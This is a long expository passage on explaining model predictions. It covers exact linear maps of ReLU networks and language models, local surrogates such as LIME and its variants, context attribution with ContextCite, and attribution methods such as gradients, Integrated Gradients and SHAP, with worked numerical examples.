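OpenBox needs the network's weights, which a company may keep secret. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation of Piecewise Linear Models Hidden behind APIs* (Cong, Chu and colleagues, 2019) presents its successor, OpenAPI, which only requires sending inputs to the model and seeing the outputs. A linear formula with d features has d + 1 unknowns, the weights and the constant, so the outputs for d + 1 inputs in the same region are enough to solve for them. OpenAPI then checks the answer with one more input.

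Suppose someone can query the two-neuron network without seeing its weights and wants to explain its output of 1.4 at (0.8, 0.1). Two nearby inputs, (0.7, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.05), give 1.2 and 1.7. The only linear formula that fits all three outputs is 2x₁ − 2x₂, which can be checked on a fourth input. At (0.8, 0.3), the formula gives 1.0 but the network gives 0.7, so the four inputs cannot all be in one region. At (0.8, 0.15), the formula and the network both give 1.3.

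OpenAPI draws inputs at random from a cube centred on the case it is explaining. If no single formula fits them all, it halves the width of the cube and draws new ones. Inputs from different regions have zero probability of fitting a single formula, so a formula that fits them all is almost certainly the right one. For a classifier, OpenAPI works with the logarithm of the ratio between two classes' probabilities, which is linear within a region.

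For an image of 784 pixels, each round takes 785 new queries. On a network with 484 hidden neurons, OpenAPI needed an average of 10.3 rounds for images of clothing and 10.8 for handwritten digits, or more than 8,000 queries per image. That is manageable for one prediction but could be burdensome for many.

### Small regions and long formulas

The number of rounds also roughly indicates how small the regions are. After ten rounds, the cube is 1/512 of its original width, and every input in it differs from the original image by less than one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. A person couldn't see the difference, but at least one of the altered images in a slightly wider cube had typically crossed a boundary.

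A cube is a demanding test because it changes all 784 pixels at once, and the region may extend much further in some directions. But Cong and colleagues also changed one pixel at a time by only 0.0001, on a scale from 0 to 1, and for about 0.5% of the clothing pictures and 1% of the digits, some of the altered images still fell outside the region.

Small regions make the exact formulas difficult to check. Sudjianto and colleagues found that networks with more weights than they need often have regions containing a single training case, which they regard as a critical problem. Suppose a region contains one past borrower, who repaid. The network has a weight for income there, but one borrower is not enough to show whether people in that region with higher incomes are more likely to repay.

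Their program merges neighbouring regions with similar formulas and absorbs the smallest regions into larger ones. The resulting list of linear models is shorter but no longer matches the original network exactly. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) also looks for larger units, comparing single polytopes to atoms and groups of them to molecules. Listing every formula is infeasible for most networks; *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) calls it "wildly impractical".

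Even the description of one region, where a single formula applies, can be too long to read. Each boundary of the region is an inequality with a weight for every pixel, so the boundaries for the 484 neurons in Cong and colleagues' network contain up to 484 × 784, or about 379,000, weights, compared with about 247,000 in the network itself.

Many of these inequalities are redundant because others already exclude the same inputs. In the constrained network for boots and bags, only two inequalities mattered for the largest polytope, one with weights resembling a boot and the other with weights resembling a bag. A large unconstrained network is unlikely to produce such a simple result.

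### Linear maps of language models

The rewriting so far depends on ReLU's on-off switches, which most recent language models lack. James Golden, an independent researcher, obtained linear formulas from them anyway. The method in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) is to run a model on a prompt, record the values of its nonlinear parts, and hold them constant while calculating the formula. Golden does this in three places:

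- **Neurons.** A common replacement for ReLU is Swish(z) = z × s(z), where s(z) rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as z increases. It is like a dimmer where ReLU has a switch. Golden keeps s(z) at the value it had for the prompt.
- **Normalisation.** Between layers, the model divides each list of numbers by a measure of its spread, to keep the values in a suitable range. Golden keeps the divisor constant.
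- **Attention.** The attention layers add up contributions from other words, using weights that depend on the prompt. Golden keeps these weights constant.

The remaining calculation is linear. The model represents each token of the prompt as a list of numbers. The calculation now multiplies each list by its own table of weights and adds up the results to get the list from which the model predicts the next token. In effect, Golden has replaced the whole model with one table per token, for this prompt only.

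The tables reproduced the outputs of several families of open models, the largest being a compressed version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. The error was around one part in a million with 32-bit numbers and one part in a thousand with 16-bit numbers. A later version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, uses 64-bit numbers on models of up to 14 billion parameters and reports an error below 10⁻¹³, which is essentially rounding error. For an eight-token prompt, the calculation took only about 10 seconds on a model with 3 billion parameters.

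Reading the result is harder because the tables are so large. In that model each token's list has 3,072 numbers, so each table has 3,072 × 3,072 entries, or about 9.4 million, and eight tokens need about 75 million. Golden summarises each table by its strongest directions, which are the combinations of inputs with the largest effect and the outputs they produce, and then finds the words closest to those directions.

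For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the input directions correspond to words such as "bridge" and "Marin", and the output directions to possible next words such as "most" and "first". Other words listed for these directions have no clear connection with the prompt, and the directions for the early layers are unintelligible. A few directions account for most of each table's effect, but an explanation based only on those is again an approximation.

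In a small pilot, Golden also took a table that a middle layer had produced for "The Golden Gate" and mixed its effect into other prompts. Qwen 3 then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. Gemma 3 continued a prompt about a trip to New York with a Broadway show called "The Golden Gate Bridge Bridge". The published examples cover only three models with one prompt each, but they suggest that the tables contain information about the concept that carries over to other prompts.

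### Why the map does not predict changes

Reproducing one output is a weak test for a linear formula. The function z² equals 9 at z = 3, and so does the formula 3z, but at z = 4 the function gives 16 and the formula gives 12. The function's true slope at 3 is 6, which correctly describes tiny changes around that point, but multiplying 6 by 3 gives 18 instead of 9. Golden found that in language models, too, a map built from the true slopes gave a result far from the actual output. Golden's own map is less arbitrary than 3z because it is built from the model's weights, but it too can match the output at one input and miss it at others.

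With Swish, holding the dimmer s(z) constant can give an effect the wrong sign. At z = −2, s(z) is about 0.119 and the output is −0.238. The frozen formula is 0.119z, so raising z to −1.9 would raise the output to −0.226. But the change also raises s(z) to 0.130, and the real output falls to −0.247. A ReLU network avoids this problem within each region because its switches don't change until a neuron's input crosses zero. In a language model, almost any change to the prompt changes every dimmer, divisor and attention weight at least slightly.

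Golden described the models as "locally linear" in the first version, but calls them "pointwise" linear in the later one and warns that the map can be extremely different a short distance away. Golden argues that this matters less for language models, since their inputs are words and there is no need to explore the space between words.

That is a fair answer to questions about tiny changes, but most questions about a prediction concern what would happen if the words were different. The natural way to test whether "Marin" affected the answer is to replace it with "Oakland", which is a much larger change than any considered above. The new prompt has its own map, so the original prompt's map cannot give the result, and one has to run the model again.

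## Fitting a simple model around one prediction

Surrogates also rely on changing an input and running the model again. A surrogate is a simple model that approximates a complex one using only its outputs, so the method works for any black box. Early surrogates were meant to approximate a model on all inputs. Later ones approximate it only near the input whose prediction someone wants explained, because even a complicated function may be simple over a small region.

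### Imitating a whole network

Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996) presented TREPAN, a program that builds a decision tree to imitate a neural network. A program that learns a tree directly from data soon runs short of cases. With 300 patients, a question four levels down may depend on only about 20 of them. TREPAN can generate more patients and use the network to classify them. If a branch contains people over 60 with high blood pressure, the program generates random patients who fit that description, and it considers at least 1,000 cases before choosing each question.

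TREPAN first extends the branch where the tree's agreement with the network could improve the most. It finds this branch by multiplying the share of cases that reach each branch by the share of those cases on which the tree and the network disagree. Craven and Shavlik limited the trees to 15 questions, but allowed questions such as "are at least two of these three conditions true?"

They compared the results with trees that a standard program, C4.5, had learned from the data alone:

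| Data set | Network accuracy (%) | C4.5 accuracy (%) | TREPAN accuracy (%) | TREPAN's agreement with network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 |
| Protein coding | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four data sets, although the difference on the promoter data could be due to chance. They were also smaller. On the protein data they had 10 questions on average, compared with 155 for C4.5.

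An explanation's agreement with the network matters more than its accuracy. On the heart data, the tree and the network disagreed on 5.9% of the 303 patients, or about 18 people. For those patients, the tree explains a decision that the network did not make. The networks were small by current standards, with at most 40 hidden neurons. Craven and Shavlik noted that some networks might need very large trees, which would be as hard to read as the networks themselves.

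### Why a smaller region should help

A short enough piece of a smooth curve is almost straight. Maratea and Ferone (2021), in *Pitfalls of Local Explainability in Complex Black-Box Models*, extend this idea to models in general. A model that needs many parameters to cover all its inputs may need only a few to cover a small region. The more irregular the model, the smaller the region has to be, and in the worst case the region is a single point.

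A simple surrogate may therefore be accurate only for changes too small to interest anyone. This problem can be serious for image networks, whose linear regions are tiny. Random forests have a different problem, because their outputs change in steps. A forest's output is constant very close to most inputs, so an accurate local surrogate would give every feature a weight of zero.

### How LIME works

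The best-known local surrogate method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). It first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise. For text, these are usually words. For an image they are superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. The method then has five steps:

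1. Make many altered copies of the input, each with a random selection of parts switched off. LIME deletes words and greys out superpixels.
2. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
3. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the original.
4. Choose a few parts, for example ten, and fit a linear formula to the recorded outputs. The formula uses a 1 for each part that is present and a 0 for each part that is missing.
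5. Read the formula's coefficients. A positive coefficient means that the part raised the output.

Suppose a model gives a film review a probability of 0.8 of being positive. The probability falls to 0.3 without the word "superb", rises to 0.9 without "dull", and is 0.5 without either. Removing "superb" lowers the probability by 0.5 when "dull" is present and by 0.4 when it is absent. If we fit a linear model to all four versions with equal weight, the coefficient of "superb" is the average of these two drops, 0.45. The coefficient of "dull" is −0.15, and the constant is 0.475. For the full review, the linear model gives 0.475 + 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.775, close to the original model's 0.8.

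In general, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g).

Here f is the original model, z is an altered copy, and z′ is its list of ones and zeros. The weight is π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original input and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. An error of 0.1 on a copy with weight 0.9 adds 0.009 to the sum. An error of 0.3 on a distant copy with weight 0.05 adds only 0.0045, so nearby copies influence the fit more. With another choice of weights, the same regression produces Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total.

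The term Ω(g) penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero if the surrogate uses at most K parts and to infinity if it uses more. Finding the best K parts exactly would take too long, so the program selects them with the lasso, a regression method that sets most weights to zero. It then fits the weights of the selected parts by least squares.

The choice of parts limits what LIME can explain. If a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", no set of superpixels can show this, because the tone covers the whole image. A linear surrogate can also fail if the model is strongly nonlinear even near the input. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the mismatch between the surrogate and the model on the altered copies and showing it to the user as a warning.

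### Finding a bad classifier

One of their examples is a classifier that separated newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The researchers trained another version after removing many such words by hand. Accuracy on the original test set fell from 94.0% to 88.6%, but accuracy on web pages about the same two subjects rose from 57.3% to 69.0%, so anyone choosing between the two classifiers by test error would have picked the one that did worse on the web pages.

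In another experiment, they deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. In its 20 training photographs, all the wolves were in snow and none of the huskies were. On 60 new photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

The researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions to graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight were correct, but the classifier had mistaken a husky on snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the superpixels that influenced each prediction.

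| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cause | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is good evidence that a local explanation can expose an obvious shortcut. But the study had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change. Snow is also easy to recognise in a highlighted patch, and many faults in real models are less visible.

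### Choosing the width

The width σ decides what counts as nearby, and different widths can produce opposite explanations. Take the function f(x) = x³ − 3x at x = 0, and fit a line to its values at −h, 0 and h. The slope is

(f(h) − f(−h)) / 2h = h² − 3.

With h = 0.5 the slope is −2.75, so the explanation is that raising x lowers the output. With h = 2 the slope is +1, and the explanation is the opposite. Both lines pass exactly through their three points, so checking the fit there would not reveal a problem with either.

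The narrow line is accurate for small changes around 0, where the function's true slope is −3. The wide line correctly predicts that moving from 0 to 2 raises the output by 2, but at x = 1 it predicts +1 and the function gives −2. Which line someone should use depends on how large a change they have in mind. A user who sees only the sign of a coefficient cannot tell which line the program used.

For tabular data, LIME's default width is ¾√n, where n is the number of features, or about 2.7 for 13 features. In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) consider this too wide to be local.

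A surrogate with a wide neighbourhood can fit well on average but poorly near the input it explains. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, tested this on a small neural network with two features. He chose 50 points where the network was undecided between two classes and fitted a surrogate around each one, using random samples with a standard deviation of 1. The average squared difference between the surrogate's probability and the network's was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood (a typical error of about 0.23), but 0.1094 within 0.3 of the centre (about 0.33). Only about 4% of the samples fall that close to the centre, so they have little effect on the fit or the overall score.

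### What LIME converges to

More samples reduce the random error in LIME's coefficients, but the values they converge to can still be misleading. Damien Garreau and Ulrike von Luxburg calculated these values for LIME's version for tabular data. Their *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) starts with the simplest case, in which the black box is a linear formula and a good explanation should recover its weights.

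By default, this version of LIME divides each feature into four bins that hold equal shares of the data. The surrogate uses a 1 if an altered copy is in the same bin as the original and a 0 if it is not. For a linear model that multiplies feature j by aⱼ, their result is equivalent to

coefficient of feature j = aⱼ × (average of xⱼ inside the bin − average of xⱼ outside it),

where both averages use LIME's distance weights. If a feature has no effect on the model, aⱼ is zero and so is the coefficient. The sign depends on the bin as well as on aⱼ. In a model where income helps, a low income can have a negative coefficient, which reasonably means that being in the low bin counted against the applicant.

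The size of a coefficient is harder to interpret. Garreau and von Luxburg tested LIME on the function 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight other features that had no effect. LIME gave x₁ and x₂ coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, although both features matter equally in the function. When the researchers changed the width from 1 to 0.53, the coefficient of x₂ became zero, which would lead a user to conclude that the model ignores x₂. This happens because, at that width, the weighted average of x₂ is the same inside and outside the bin, so the difference in the formula is zero.

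The binning causes this distortion. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) proves that without bins, LIME recovers the weights of a linear model as the number of samples grows. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) finds that LIME gives meaningful explanations of linear models and simple decision trees that classify text. But Garreau and von Luxburg's later paper, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), finds that on tabular data LIME can produce misleading artefacts for models that divide the input space into blocks, as trees do.

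### Different samples, different explanations

LIME chooses its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same prediction can give different coefficients. Garreau and von Luxburg's error bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many samples.

Narrowing the neighbourhood increases the random error. With σ = 0.25, a copy at a distance of 1 has a weight of exp(−16), or about one ten-millionth. If most copies are that far away, a few close ones determine the explanation, and these change from run to run. Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025) cite this in *ABLE* as a main cause of LIME's instability. A user who widens the neighbourhood to steady the coefficients may get the same wrong sign every time, as with the cubic function.

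For images, LIME's explanation also depends heavily on how the image is divided into parts. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) tested LIME on scanned documents and found that this segmentation had the largest effect on whether repeated runs agreed. Ordinary superpixels broke the text into many irregular fragments. Methods that followed the page layout usually produced fewer and more meaningful parts, so LIME had fewer coefficients to estimate.

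Using census data, Burger found that changing how the program drew its samples changed the surrogates' coefficients without a comparable change in how well they matched the black box on new samples. This subtler instability is Breiman's Rashomon effect among surrogates of the same model.

Many altered copies also describe people who could not exist. Burger drew samples around 250 people in the census data, using five numerical features, and 72.86% of the samples contained an impossible value, such as negative capital gains. When the sampling preserved the correlations between features, the figure was 73.20%. Both figures are high mostly because capital gains and capital losses are zero for most people, so random noise makes each of them negative about half the time. The chance that at least one is negative is then 1 − ½ × ½, or 75%.

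Since no training case looked like this, the model's outputs for such samples may be close to arbitrary, yet these outputs influence the coefficients. One remedy is to replace the invented people with real ones who have similar records. But Maratea and Ferone point out that explanations become unreliable where there are few similar cases, and predictions about these unusual cases may be the ones people most want explained.

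### Repairs to LIME

Researchers have tried to fix LIME by changing the samples, the surrogate or both. HF-LIME, a method by Shrestha and colleagues, changes both. It draws most of its samples close to the input, as an earlier variant called LEMON does, whereas LIME samples widely and gives distant samples a low weight. HF-LIME also replaces LIME's straight line with a formula that can bend, made from terms such as ReLU(x − t) and ReLU(t − x), which change slope at t.

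The researchers tested the methods on five data sets with three kinds of black box. The results below show the typical error in the predicted probability for a neural network trained on a data set about wine:

| Width | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 0.219 | 0.142 | 0.051 |
| 1.0 | 0.262 | 0.205 | 0.106 |
| 2.7 (default) | 0.499 | 0.273 | 0.202 |

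Across all the tests, HF-LIME's error was 64.8% lower than LIME's on average and 32% lower than LEMON's. LEMON fits a straight line, as LIME does, but its error was 47% lower than LIME's, so better sampling accounts for much of the gain. The test samples came from the same procedure that LEMON and HF-LIME use for fitting, which may favour them somewhat. At LIME's default width, HF-LIME was still typically wrong by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its formula is also harder to read, because a feature no longer has a single slope.

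ABLE, the method of Khadka and colleagues, focuses on the boundary where the model's decision changes. When an input is far from the boundary, every altered copy may get the same decision, and a surrogate can match them all without indicating where the boundary is. ABLE therefore takes each point near the input and searches for a very small change that reverses the decision, then for a small change that reverses it back. This gives a pair of points on either side of the boundary and close to it, and ABLE fits a logistic regression to many such pairs.

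The researchers tested four versions of ABLE on 18 combinations of six data sets and three types of neural network. Compared with LIME and three of its variants, ABLE matched the network best in 16 combinations and was the most stable in 12. Its coefficients describe the nearest part of the boundary, so they are more useful to a rejected applicant who wants to know what would lead to approval than to someone who wants to know how small changes would affect the probability.

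Others have used trees as local surrogates. An ordinary tree changes its output abruptly at each question. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, convert such a tree into a small neural network with gradual transitions, then adjust it to match the black box near the input. They report that on several data sets this network matched the black box consistently better than linear surrogates or ordinary trees did, but required more computation. They also list 13 earlier variants of LIME, including one that replaces random sampling with a fixed procedure so that repeated runs give the same explanation, though that explanation may still be wrong.

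### Removing passages from a prompt

The same procedure works on language models. People often give a model documents along with a question and want to know which passages led to the answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) randomly removes about half of the sentences in the documents and calculates the probability that the model would still write the original answer. It repeats this with different selections, then fits a linear formula with one weight per sentence.

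The formula predicts log(p/(1 − p)) instead of p. This number is 0 when p is 0.5 and about 2.2 when p is 0.9. It has no upper or lower limit, so a linear formula can't predict an impossible value for it, whereas LIME sometimes predicted impossible values in the OpenBox tests.

In one example, the documents contained 98 sentences about Antarctica, and ContextCite needed only 32 altered prompts. With more weights than measurements, ordinary regression could fit the measurements perfectly in infinitely many ways. The lasso can still work because it looks for a solution in which most weights are zero, and usually only a few sentences affect a given statement. Here two sentences mattered, and the effect of removing both was almost equal to the sum of their separate effects, so a linear formula fitted well.

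Removing one sentence at a time would have taken 98 runs and could miss repeated information. Suppose two sentences contain the same fact, and the model's score is 4 if at least one is present and 0 if both are missing. Removing only one leaves the score at 4, so both would appear irrelevant. Random removal deletes both in a quarter of the prompts, and an ordinary linear fit to all four combinations gives each sentence a weight of 2.

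Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on summaries and answers from two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. Removing the sentences ContextCite ranked highest generally reduced the probability of the original statement more than removing those chosen by other methods, such as ones based on the model's attention weights. ContextCite's own weights also predicted the effects of new random removals well. In tests with prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a document, ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential passage more than 95% of the time.

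Running the model repeatedly takes a lot of computation, which becomes a problem with long conversations. *Tokengeist* (2026) applied ContextCite to conversations with AI agents, using 64 runs of the model for each explanation, whereas methods that use attention weights needed one. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) combines the two approaches by learning to use attention weights to predict the effect of removing each passage. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many runs are enough to guarantee a good estimate of these effects, provided the model meets a stability condition.

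When a company does not reveal its model's probabilities, a program can instead measure how much the answer changes when the prompt is altered. Dehghani (2025), in *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, does this for individual words in a prompt. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) trains another network to imitate how models such as GPT-4o mini relate prompts to answers. This surrogate has about 181 million parameters, so people can use its scores but cannot read it the way they can read LIME's formula.

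A low score is also ambiguous, because the passage may be irrelevant or the model may have already learned its content in training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a passage about a command in version 1 of pandas, a data-analysis library. The passage supports the answer, but removing it changes little if the model learned the same fact in training. The researchers compared how ContextCite and three other methods ranked passages before and after training a model on some of the information. For Llama 3 8B, the agreement between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical.

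Trinh and colleagues call such scores unfaithful, but whether they are depends on what the scores are meant to measure. If the model would have given the same answer without the passage, a low score accurately reflects the passage's effect on the answer. The score is misleading only if someone takes it as a measure of how well the passage supports the answer. A program that discards low-scoring passages could delete the evidence a reader needs to check the answer.

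## Dividing a prediction among its inputs

An attribution is a number that represents one feature's share in a prediction. LIME's coefficients are attributions, but they need not add up to any particular total. Other methods compare the output with the output at a reference input, called the baseline, and divide the whole difference among the features. The best known are Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Both describe how a prediction came to differ from the baseline. People often use them to predict what would happen if a feature changed, but they can be no better than guessing for that purpose.

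### Slopes

The simplest attribution is the gradient, a list of slopes, one for each feature. The slope ∂f/∂xᵢ measures how fast the output changes as feature i increases and the others stay fixed. In a linear model, the slopes are the weights. In a ReLU network, they are the weights of the linear formula for the region containing the input, which are the same numbers that OpenBox finds. Backpropagation computes all the slopes in one backward pass, so the method takes little compute even for large images.

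Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used gradients to map what an image classifier responds to. In these saliency maps, the brightest pixels are those where a small change would most alter a class's score.

A slope doesn't account for the amount of a feature. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a formula for someone's capital in ten years, 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts in two investments. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so the next pound should go into the second investment. But if the investor had £100,000 in the first and £1,000 in the second, the first would produce £105,000 and the second only £10,000.

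These last two figures are the slopes multiplied by the inputs. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) applied the same multiplication to neural networks and produced clearer maps. In a linear model, xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ is exactly how much the output would fall if the feature were set to zero. In other models it is an estimate that assumes the slope stays the same as the feature goes to zero.

Gradient times input can miss an effect completely. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-neuron network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so gradient times input is also zero, even though reducing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

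The total of the attributions can also be too large. For f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), the output is 1. The slope for each feature is the value of the other, which is 1, so gradient times input gives each feature 1, for a total of 2. Each number is right by itself, since setting either feature to zero removes the whole output, but adding them counts that output twice.

### The average slope along a path

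Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, avoids both errors by measuring the slopes all the way from the baseline x′ to the input x. The attribution of feature i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

The integral is the average slope along the straight line from the baseline (α = 0) to the input (α = 1). In practice, a program approximates it by averaging the slopes at 20 to 300 points on the line.

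For the flat network with baseline 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path to x = 2 and 0 over the second half. The average slope is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in the output. For x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0), the points on the line are (α, α), and the slope for x₁ at each point is α. The average of α between 0 and 1 is 1/2, so x₁ and x₂ each get 1/2. The total is now 1, which equals the change in the output.

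The attributions add up to the total change in the output for nearly any network, because slope times distance, summed over many small steps, gives that change. But the method needs slopes, so it cannot explain a random forest, whose output changes in jumps.

### The average over all orders

Shapley values need only the model's outputs. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide what a group of players earns by cooperating. To apply them to a model, a program starts with every feature removed, adds the features back one at a time, and credits each with the resulting change in the output. A feature's credit depends on the order, so its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

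In the earlier film review, "superb" raises the probability of a positive verdict by 0.4 if it is added before "dull" and by 0.5 if it is added after. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.45, which is the same as its LIME coefficient, and the value of "dull" is again −0.15. Adding both values to 0.5, the probability with neither word, gives exactly the model's 0.8.

For n features the formula is

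φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The sum runs over every set S of features other than i, where |S| is the number of features in S and v(S) is the output when only those features are present. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before feature i.

For the function x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), changing the first feature from 0 to 1 adds nothing to the output, and changing the second adds 1. Each feature comes second in half of the orders, so averaging over the orders gives each a credit of 1/2, the same as Integrated Gradients.

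Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can divide the same prediction differently. If the function is the smaller of x₁ and x₂, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives x₁ the whole output of 1, because x₁ is smaller all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each feature 1/2, because the output stays at 0 until both features have been switched from their baseline values to their input values. Sundararajan and colleagues considered the choice between the two results "somewhat subjective".

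*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) relates Shapley values to Integrated Gradients. The Shapley method moves features one at a time, each in a single jump from its baseline value to its actual value, while Integrated Gradients moves all the features together. For a smooth function, splitting each feature's move into many tiny steps and averaging over all orders of those steps would give a result that approaches Integrated Gradients.

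### How SHAP estimates Shapley values

Thirty features form about a billion sets, far too many to try for each prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed how to estimate Shapley values from a sample of them. Their framework is called SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), and its general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, works much like LIME. It removes random sets of features and fits a linear formula to the model's outputs:

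g = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ,

where zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is not. What differs from LIME is the weighting. An altered input with s of the n features present has the weight

(n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)],

where C(n, s) is the number of sets of that size. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, and no penalty for complexity, a regression on all the sets has the Shapley values as its coefficients. A regression on a sample estimates them.

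With ten features, Kernel SHAP gives a set of one or nine features a weight of 0.1, and a set of five a weight of about 0.0014. LIME's weights fall with distance from the original input, so an input with only one feature left counts for little, whereas Kernel SHAP weights it as heavily as an input with only one feature missing. These two kinds of input tell us the most about a single feature, because they show what it does alone and what changes when only that feature is missing.

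The weight is infinite for s = 0 and s = n, so the formula must match the model exactly when no features are present and when all are. In the film review, LIME's formula fell slightly short of the model's output because its constant was too low. Kernel SHAP must use 0.5 as its constant, so it reaches 0.8.

Some types of model allow quicker calculations. For a linear model whose features are independent, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times its value minus its average, wᵢ(xᵢ − average of xᵢ). Deep SHAP, a version for neural networks, passes credit back through the layers instead of treating the network as a whole.

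Sundararajan and Najmi found that this shortcut loses an advantage of Shapley values, which are the same for any two networks that compute the same function. For the product of three features, all equal to 1 and with a baseline of 0, Shapley values give each feature 1/3. If a network multiplies x₁ by x₂ and then by x₃, the layer-by-layer method gives 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If the network multiplies x₂ by x₃ first, the method gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

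### What removing a feature means

A review with a word missing is still text, but most medical models cannot run without the patient's age, so the program has to put something in its place. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes 26 explanation methods that remove features in one way or another. Three substitutes are common for Shapley values:

- **A fixed baseline.** The program uses the feature's value in one reference input, such as the average age.
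- **Random draws.** It takes the value from cases picked at random from the data, whatever the features still present, and averages the outputs.
- **Matching draws.** It takes the value only from cases that agree with the features still present, and averages the outputs.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show how much the choice of draws matters. Their example is a model that returns x₁ and ignores x₂. In the data, the two features are always equal, with both 0 in half of the cases and both 1 in the rest. At (1, 1) the output is 1 and the average output is 1/2, which leaves 1/2 to divide. If a missing feature's value is drawn at random from all cases, x₂ never affects the output, so x₁ gets the whole 1/2. If it is drawn only from cases that match the known feature, x₁ must be 1 whenever x₂ is 1, so adding x₂ first raises the expected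 output from 1/2 to 1. Averaging over both orders gives each feature 1/4, although the model never uses x₂.

Janzing and colleagues consider this a mistake, because changing x₂ would do nothing. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that it could lead an auditor to conclude, wrongly, that a model uses a forbidden feature. They trained a linear model that ignored seven of the ten features in a diabetes dataset, and matching draws still gave those seven some credit. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data left no two patients with the same value for any feature, so each patient matched only themselves and all ten features got identical attributions.

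*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) notes that matching draws, by contrast, can expose a proxy, as when a lender's model uses the neighbourhood as a stand-in for race. Random draws would give race no credit, because the model doesn't use it directly. They can also create impossible inputs, as LIME's sampling does, for example by replacing x₃ alone when it is always the product of x₁ and x₂. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between matching and random draws a catch-22.

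Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with matching draws but approximated it with random ones, as the most common software still does. Researchers continue to work on the original definition. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), for instance, estimates it with the large pretrained networks that now lead the rankings on tabular data. Random draws seem better for finding out what a model uses, and matching draws for finding out which facts about a person help to predict the model's output. Correlated features cause some difficulties with both methods. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

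### Features that act only together

For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both give 1/2 and 1/2. They give the same numbers for the average, (x₁ + x₂)/2, which behaves quite differently:

| Features present | Output of x₁x₂ | Output of (x₁ + x₂)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

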